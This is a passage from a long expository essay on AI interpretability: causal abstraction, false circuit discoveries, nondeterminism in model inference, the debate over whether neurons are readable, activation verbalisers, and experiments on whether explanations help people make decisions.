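g1 + g2 − g3

For the applicant at (3, 1), this is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, the correct excess. For (5, 2), it is 0 + 5 − 2 = 3. To give the first applicant an excess of 3 while holding g1 and g3 fixed, the researcher has to raise g2 from 3 to 4. The score becomes 4, as the algorithm requires, and the same method works for every pair of applicants. B now passes a test for A's algorithm, although it still calculates the score as it did before, without using the new unit.

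Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in language models in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the usual way, and add a unit that records whether the subject is male or female but doesn't affect the output. A linear translation can join this unit to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The model then appears to contain a rule it has never followed, that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Real models don't need an added unit for this to happen, because they already contain many directions that distinguish inputs without affecting the output in question. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found false features of this kind using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations.

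These results cast more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. The original B fails the test for A's algorithm under every possible translation, so its hidden layer does not carry out that algorithm. A pass does not show how much of the match comes from the network and how much from the translation.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Many philosophers responded by tightening the definition. Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep a minimal one, under which a network *implements* an algorithm if any translation makes the two match. This definition is still meaningful, because a person who has the translation can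 control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour well.

They argue that a good explanation has to work beyond the cases researchers have already tested. People want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and they often have only a vague idea of the task. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation when the pictures are of shapes and faces. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, that algorithm was a poor explanation of her earlier success, however well it fitted her earlier answers.

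The version of B with an idle unit shows the difference. It implements A's algorithm under the minimal definition. But suppose the unit that stores the debt is stuck at zero. According to the algorithm, the applicant at (3, 1) should now score 2, because only the excess is left. A's score does fall to 2 without h2, but B's stays at 3, so the algorithm explains A but only fits B.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this reply. A translation they trained on sentences with one set of names no longer matched well when they tested it on another set, so a translation that has memorised its examples can fail on new ones. Easier tests may not reveal the memorisation, since some of their translations did work on unseen examples of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers used linear translations to find the variables behind a model's answers, and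 could then predict how the model would do on altered versions of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version might use a different currency.

The reply is convincing, but accepting it means conceding that an intervention alone can't prove an explanation right. Supporters of circuit analysis also have to show that their explanations predict new cases, which is how Fleisher wants people to judge LIME.

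### Many circuits for one network

Even with a fixed method and strict criteria, researchers may find several incompatible explanations of one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit in it.

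There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. To explain how the network computes XOR, a researcher must identify which intermediate steps it uses and which units carry them out.

The researchers first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret its units as logical steps consistent with their values, or more than 45,000 interpretations in total. In a second approach, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent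 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that more than one mapping can link the same network to the same algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because fewer units were left over, but it stopped falling at about four functions. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

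These networks are still far from language models, and most of the circuits only had to give the right output. A test that also changed units outside the circuit might eliminate many of them. Preferring the simplest circuit would help less. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one, and in their experiments this preference still left more than one explanation.

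They also ask whether uniqueness is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If a lender only wants to predict and control a network, it can use any circuit that works. But critics of post hoc explanation have asked how the network actually reached its decision, and a lender can't show that with one circuit out of thousands that work. Rudin pointed out that many different models can fit the same data, and similarly, many different circuits can fit the same model.

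### Structure in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will appear to respond by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several patterns in its internal values were correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the internal values with some success. The random network had learned nothing about films or praise. It probably passed on some information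 about which words were in the sentence, and the classifier learned how those words related to positive reviews.

The same paper collects similar results for most methods in the field. Sparse autoencoders have found features that look meaningful in random transformers, and circuit searches have found circuits in random networks. The paper also includes saliency maps, which had the problem first. Mechanistic methods evidently do not avoid false discoveries just by looking inside the network.

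The most direct remedy is to extend the test that Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps, counting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network than in copies with random weights. When Méloux and colleagues did this for classifiers trained on internal values, some false discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They regard this test as "a very low bar", and passing it proves no more here than it did for saliency maps.

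Their broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest value of

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

where D measures the error. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest value, the questions are not enough to decide between them.

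Suppose the questions about the loan networks cover only the score an applicant gets. "Excess plus debt" and B's algorithm then both have an error of zero for A. If the questions also cover what happens when someone sets h1 to zero, only the first has an error of zero. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report such ties and other uncertainty, as a medical trial reports a margin of error. Their proposal is only a sketch, and they admit that asking enough questions to tell the explanations apart could require an impractical number of experiments.

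### Below the circuit

A circuit describes the mathematics of a network, which a computer carries out only approximately. Software usually picks each token of a language model's answer at random, according to the probabilities the model has calculated. At a setting called *temperature zero*, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always lead to the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

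For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

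The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer kept three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. Adding the two fours first would give 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. A language model performs sums with thousands of terms, and the software splits these sums up differently depending on its workload.

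Thinking Machines traced the variation in answers to the number of requests a server is handling. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but this plays no part in a typical forward pass, where repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result. A server processes several users' prompts together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect is usually far too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first. The chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the answer may change too.

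The lab rewrote the relevant software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 42.

A circuit analysis of the Feynman prompt would normally be the same for all 1,000 runs, because the prompt and the weights were the same. It might show that "Queens" and "New York City" were nearly tied, which would explain why a rounding difference could matter. It couldn't explain why one particular user got the rarer answer, because that takes run transparency in Creel's sense, including a record of the batches. Leaving out these details is harmless for most purposes, as it is here, where both answers are true. It matters more to someone investigating a single harmful decision, who may rerun the prompt and end up analysing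 a different answer.

The gap is wider for *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web search. Suppose an agent asked to book the cheapest flight takes 40 steps of 500 tokens each. That is 20,000 forward passes, while an attribution graph covers the choice of one token. If the agent books the wrong flight, the reason may be a price that a website showed at the time and has since changed. An investigator would have to start with a log of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. A circuit analysis could help once the log had narrowed the problem down to a few passes, for instance if the agent had received the right price and still picked another flight.

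### Differences of kind and of degree

A mechanistic account leaves things out, as a post hoc explanation does, and the theory of causal abstraction places both on a single scale. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), the set of a network's input-output pairs is a causal abstraction of it with only two variables. "The score is the larger of the two figures" is such an abstraction, and it is true of both loan networks. "Excess plus debt" adds an intermediate variable and is true only of A. LIME's formula approximates the two-variable description for applicants near (3, 1). A list of all eleven operations would be at the most detailed end of the scale, but even that would omit the rounding and the hardware.

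Circuits also share many of the weaknesses of these other methods. Like Shapley values, they depend on the analyst's choices, and different choices can lead to incompatible results. Méloux and colleagues classify every explanation of a network as a surrogate model, the term critics use for LIME's formulas. It would be inconsistent to reject LIME because it simplifies and accept a circuit that does the same.

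A circuit differs in kind from a surrogate in the evidence that can count against it. Scores alone can't distinguish A from B, but copying a single hidden unit can. With a circuit, researchers can therefore investigate Rudin's criticism that a surrogate may match a model's outputs for different reasons. They can still get the answer wrong, as the idle unit in B shows, particularly if they accept a match without checking what else the circuit predicts.

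## How much of a large network can people read?

Researchers can test a circuit by copying a hidden unit's value from one run into another, but most circuits tested this way come from tiny networks or single prompts. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the steps Claude takes to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some researchers think the approach can't go much further because large networks aren't the kind of thing that can be understood part by part. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped pioneer the study of individual units, argued instead that large networks have been fairly readable all along.

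### Studying the whole before the parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the pessimistic case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They class deep networks with weather, brains and societies as complex systems, whose behaviour arises from so many interacting parts that a list of the parts doesn't explain it. Weather forecasters, for example, track fronts and pressure systems rather than individual air molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could shorten an account of a huge model enough for a person to understand it without losing what matters.

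A study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, shows how hard it is to read a large network. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) examines how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers found a small set of attention heads that do this, some of which seemed to track whether an option was first, second or third in the list. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

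Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop, researchers start with a high-level property such as honesty. They compare a network's internal values on honest and dishonest prompts, find the overall pattern that separates the two, and strengthen or weaken it to see whether the output changes.

This method also looks inside the network, so the disagreement is narrower than the title of their article suggests. Swapping Texas features for California features is a similar experiment on a smaller scale. The main difference is that a top-down researcher doesn't have to find out how the network produces the pattern. Kästner and Crook also compare networks to living things, yet they conclude that researchers should look for mechanisms. Biology gives some support to both sides. A change to a single building block of haemoglobin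 explains sickle-cell anaemia, but no molecule explains why an epidemic spreads faster in one city than in another. Researchers can't tell just from a system's complexity which of its behaviours will have short explanations.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility* leads to a related argument. Some calculations have a shortcut. For example, a person can add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by working out 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 instead of doing 999 additions. An irreducible calculation has no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step.

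Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, fills in a grid of black and white cells row by row. The colour of each new cell depends on the three cells above it. If the left one is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left one is black, the new cell is black only when both of the others are white. When the first row has a single black cell, the middle column of the resulting pattern looks random. Wolfram expects that nobody can find the colour of a cell a million rows down with much less work than computing all the rows above it.

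In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram suggests that training assembles pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job, much as someone might build a wall from stones found in a field instead of making bricks. The wall stands, but there may be no good reason for any particular stone's shape.

Irreducibility prevents people from predicting a result without running the calculation, but it need not prevent them from explaining the result, since researchers can run a network as often as they like. Claude used its Texas features to reach "Austin" whether or not anyone could have predicted that answer without running the model. Wolfram also accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets that people can describe simply. Irreducibility would be a greater problem for guaranteeing how a network will behave on untried inputs, which many supporters of mechanistic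 interpretability hope to do.

### Why Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority

In March 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was putting less work into sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a list of features. The team had tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the detector's training data.

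The researchers compared a *linear probe*, a detector that uses a weighted sum of all the internal values at some point in the model, with a detector that used only a few of the autoencoder's features. If those features were the model's real concepts, a few should have been enough to capture harmful intent, and a detector built on them should have picked up fewer accidental patterns.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with more features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

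This result points to a weakness in the autoencoder more than in the network. The probe found information about harmful intent in the model's internal values, and the autoencoder's list of features had lost some of it. But an autoencoder may turn up something nobody thought to look for, while a probe finds only what its builder trains it to find. The team kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among others.

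Other researchers had already measured how much the feature lists lose. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original values at one layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert prediction quality into computing power accurately, and that he thought nobody really knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

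By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved further away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, describes their shift towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, with regular tests of whether their methods help.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models, and set the goal that by 2027 interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model. He saw a race between this research and the growing power of AI, and wanted more people to work on interpretability. He makes a strong case that people need to understand these systems, but that doesn't show that they can. By his own figures, much remained to be found, since Anthropic had identified about 30 million features in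 a medium-sized model and he thought that even a small one might contain a billion concepts.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata's essay challenges an assumption that Amodei and DeepMind's researchers had largely shared, that a network's own units are too tangled to read directly. Cammarata had once helped persuade people of that view. At OpenAI, he and Chris Olah studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that seems to have several unrelated functions. The leading explanation for such neurons became superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

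In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the famous "cats and cars" neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron detects one feature rather than two unrelated ones.

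Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019 he and Olah saw a car feature spread across several dog-detecting neurons and assumed that later neurons recombined it. He now reports that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit that spreads out a feature and later recombines it.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against superposition as the explanation for the original layer,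 because superposition should have made the smallest versions mix the most unrelated things.

The earlier figures for language models were also very low. When Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't suggest what it might be for. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

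A pole is one sign of a neuron's value. A ReLU unit's value is never negative, but a neuron in these newer models can have either sign because its value is the product of two numbers. One of them, the gate, first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The other number can be positive or negative. If the gate starts at 3, the neuron's value is about 5.7 when the other number is 2, and about −5.7 when it is −2. The neuron can so do one job when it is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. The figure of 90 per cent counts these two jobs separately, so it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of neurons do only one thing.

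Cammarata thinks much of what still looks polysemantic comes from neurons growing to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron look polysemantic. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to other things too, until researchers noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". Their tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

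Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact number. Neurons look less specialised when weak activations are counted. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90 per cent figure is also hard to check because it depends on what counts as "one thing", and a generous analyst can nearly always find a heading broad enough for two topics. A V shape explains the old neuron well only if the neuron also responds to other V shapes.

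### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, offer a more demanding test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, acting as a judge, had to predict from the description what the neuron would do.

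The judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but random text is a fairly easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of passage. Out of 10,000 passages, it would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick 495 of the others, so only about one in six of its picks would be right.

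In a harder test, the judge predicted a neuron's value token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted the judge's values. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions are more than broad labels. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

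In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

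### The replies to Cammarata

Christopher Potts of Stanford University defended interpretability research against its sceptics in 2025. But according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that he doesn't have a full solution. He also acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

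Potts's description was reasonable for an essay offered as a hypothesis. It fits the later experiments less well, but they also have limits. Tigges and colleagues also reported that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's *loss*, its error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9 per cent. If most neurons hardly matter at any given moment, people have much less to read.

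*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the group inneratom-ai, points out that this figure comes from a single model. The group tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one has to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person working without a break would need 33 days to read the neurons for one token.

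inneratom-ai found that Tigges and colleagues had left the expert that processes every token out of their count. With it included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent, or 12 per cent if the researcher ranks all of them together. The router may also make neurons look more specific than they are. A neuron that responds to "court" in any sense would look purely legal if the router sent it only legal texts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent specificity came from this sorting, but it hasn't yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used. It also plans to test the 90 per cent claim.

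Even if neurons are easy to interpret, other parts of a network may not be. Transformers have a *residual stream*, a running list of values that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks the residual stream probably compresses features in something like superposition, because it has more to store in less room. She thinks the neurons probably don't, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, Cammarata's conclusion about neurons could be correct, but researchers would still need a way to separate the features in the stream. Researchers also need to explain attention heads separately.

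People outside the large AI companies also don't know how far the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs. testingthewaters (2026) raises this problem in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but thinks it is reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over.

### Labels, predictions and computation

The figures of 90 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Loan network A shows how much such measures can differ. Suppose a researcher labels h2 "debt" and h1 "active when missed payments exceed debt". Every hidden unit then has a correct label. The label for h1 also predicts perfectly whether h1 will be active for any applicant, but it doesn't give the amount by which missed payments exceed debt. If the researcher replaces h1 with 1 whenever the label applies and with 0 otherwise, the applicant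 at (3, 1) scores 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 3, and gets the loan that the real network refuses.

| Measure | What it requires | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons with a label | Someone can name one main job | About 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B (Cammarata) |
| Share of behaviour a description predicts | The description predicts when and how strongly a neuron fires | 95% accuracy against random text, and 73% of the repairable damage (Tigges and colleagues) |
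| Share of the computation accounted for | The explanation can take the place of the network's own steps | Less than 0.01% of the best models (Hilton) |

Hilton's number is an estimate, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the share of a model's computation that an explanation accounts for. Bushnaq's approach is one of the better candidates. It replaces part of a model with its explanation and expresses the resulting drop in performance as an equivalent amount of training. Even a small drop can be serious, because under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, doubling the computing power used in training lowers a model's loss by only about 3.4 per cent. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss therefore cancels most of the gain from a doubling.

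The 73 per cent comes from replacing one neuron at a time while the rest of the network runs normally, so it can't be read as a share of the whole model either. If a researcher replaced all the neurons at once, each would receive slightly wrong inputs from the layer before, and the errors could build up over dozens of layers. Cammarata's evidence is strong enough to reject the old belief that hardly any neuron means anything. But a label for every neuron still wouldn't explain how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine to produce one token.

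### Putting internal values into English

Another approach is to have a language model do the reading. An *activation verbaliser* is trained to take another model's internal values as input and describe them in English. It can produce a description in seconds, whereas a researcher might need a day to work out a circuit. Training one is difficult because nobody has the correct descriptions for it to learn from.

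A *natural language autoencoder* gets round this by adding a second network, which reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original values. If x stands for the values, V for the verbaliser and R for the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average of

|x − R(V(x))|²

This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features. A description that omits something important should lead to a poor reconstruction, so training rewards the verbaliser for including it.

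Rudin's objection to surrogates could also apply to a verbaliser, since it is a second model describing the first. It is also a large neural network, so Berry would count it as another black box. Unlike LIME, however, a verbaliser reads the network's internal values, so it can distinguish networks whose outputs always match. For the applicant at (3, 1), network A's hidden values are 2 and 1, and a good description would be "missed payments exceed debt by 2, and debt is 1". Network B's hidden values are 0 and 3, and the description should mention only the three missed payments.

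A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser describes B's values as "three missed payments and a debt of 10,000 dollars". B's hidden layer doesn't contain this applicant's debt, so the verbaliser must have guessed it. The reconstructor can ignore the debt and still return 0 and 3 with zero error. The two networks might also come to give words private meanings that work for reconstruction but mislead human readers.

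Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by editing the description and putting the values reconstructed from it back into the original network. In A, changing "debt is 1" to "debt is 2" should change the hidden values to 2 and 2 and raise the score to 4, as patching did. In B, changing the debt from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars should not change the values or the score, which would show that the network wasn't using the debt here. Rudin's criticism therefore applies fully to an untested description, but less to a claim that has passed such a test. A single paragraph may contain a dozen claims, and each needs its own test.

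The method also partly tests Fazi's argument. If some of a network's abstractions have no human equivalent, part of its internal values should remain impossible to reconstruct from English descriptions, however good the verbaliser becomes. But a large reconstruction error could also just mean that the verbaliser describes the values poorly, and a small error wouldn't refute her argument unless people could understand the descriptions as well as the reconstructor decodes them.

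## What each kind of explanation helps people to do

Fleisher and Esposito both judge an explanation by what its reader can do with it. Researchers can test this by giving an explanation to some people but not others and comparing how well the two groups perform. They can test analyses of a network's internals in a similar way, since an engineer who can read internal values should find faults that other engineers miss. So far, both kinds of explanation have helped less than their supporters hoped.

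### Noticing a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a readable model makes mistakes easier to catch. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added a set amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight.

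People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was usually more accurate than they were.

The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

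This probably happened because the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the formula and the black box almost disappeared. A bank could copy both measures without explaining its model, by asking loan officers for their own judgement before showing them the score and by flagging applicants who differ from most past ones.

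These were readable models of the type Rudin recommends, and people saw the actual formula that produced the prediction, so even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help. However, the participants were laypeople recruited online. Experts with more time may do better, as Rudin's team did when it used readable results to find errors in New York's electrical data.

### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

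The largest recent summary of how well people work with AI is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It combines 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI, reported in 420 papers that AI agents found and coded. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.53. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people without it.

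Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In those, people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that it can't show that the explanations caused the difference, since those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. A chatbot's explanation may also contain useful facts about the task, which could help people whether or not the explanation described how the chatbot reached its answer.

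How much an explanation helps seems to depend a good deal on what the reader already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people classified texts with an AI's help. In one, they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little. According to the reanalysis, this was because the explanations in the second task offered little that people couldn't see for themselves.

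Some researchers now train language models to write useful explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI. The researchers collected these decisions, trained a simulator to imitate them, and used it to train a language model to write better explanations. People who read these explanations were right 63.8 per cent of the time. Five other types of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but with each of them people recognised at most half of the AI-written texts.

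The same experiment shows that testing explanations on AI stand-ins can give misleading results. With the untrained explanations, a language model acting as a participant was right 76.4 per cent of the time, while real people did little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text. Training for usefulness also does not reward a system for describing its own calculation accurately.

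### Explanations for doctors

Some of the most careful trials come from medicine, and they show modest benefits. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless lesions they identified correctly, was 79.9 per cent without explanations and 82.7 per cent with them. The gain of 2.8 points is statistically significant but small (d = 0.29, on a scale like that of g). Accuracy rose for 34 doctors, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

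The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions, then to 88.5 per cent with the maps, a further gain that could be chance. The surgeons had also had more practice by the time they saw the maps, so the experiment gives little reason to think the maps helped. Even a perfectly faithful map would only have shown experts where to look on a scan they were already studying.

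Good trials are rare. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in clinics and found that 15 didn't mention explainability. Two gave clinicians explanations, but none of the 20 tested whether explanations changed a decision.

Many studies measure trust instead, and people can trust a system more without using it better. In one experiment covered by the imaging review, 118 people without medical training rated counterfactual explanations above LIME and relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These are questionnaire ratings, so they don't show that anyone would make a better diagnosis. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model but relied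 on it no more than the others did.

Trust can also do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations written to persuade, neutral explanations, and predictions with no explanation. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. A persuasive explanation may still pass Esposito's test, since listeners can respond to it, even if it makes them less likely to notice a mistake.

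### Contesting a refusal

European and American laws require explanations partly so that people can challenge decisions. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people who receive a reason for a refusal are more likely to get it overturned. Much of the argument about this is sceptical. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a hypothetical applicant whom a lender refused for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She knows why she didn't get the loan, but she has no evidence that the decision was wrong.

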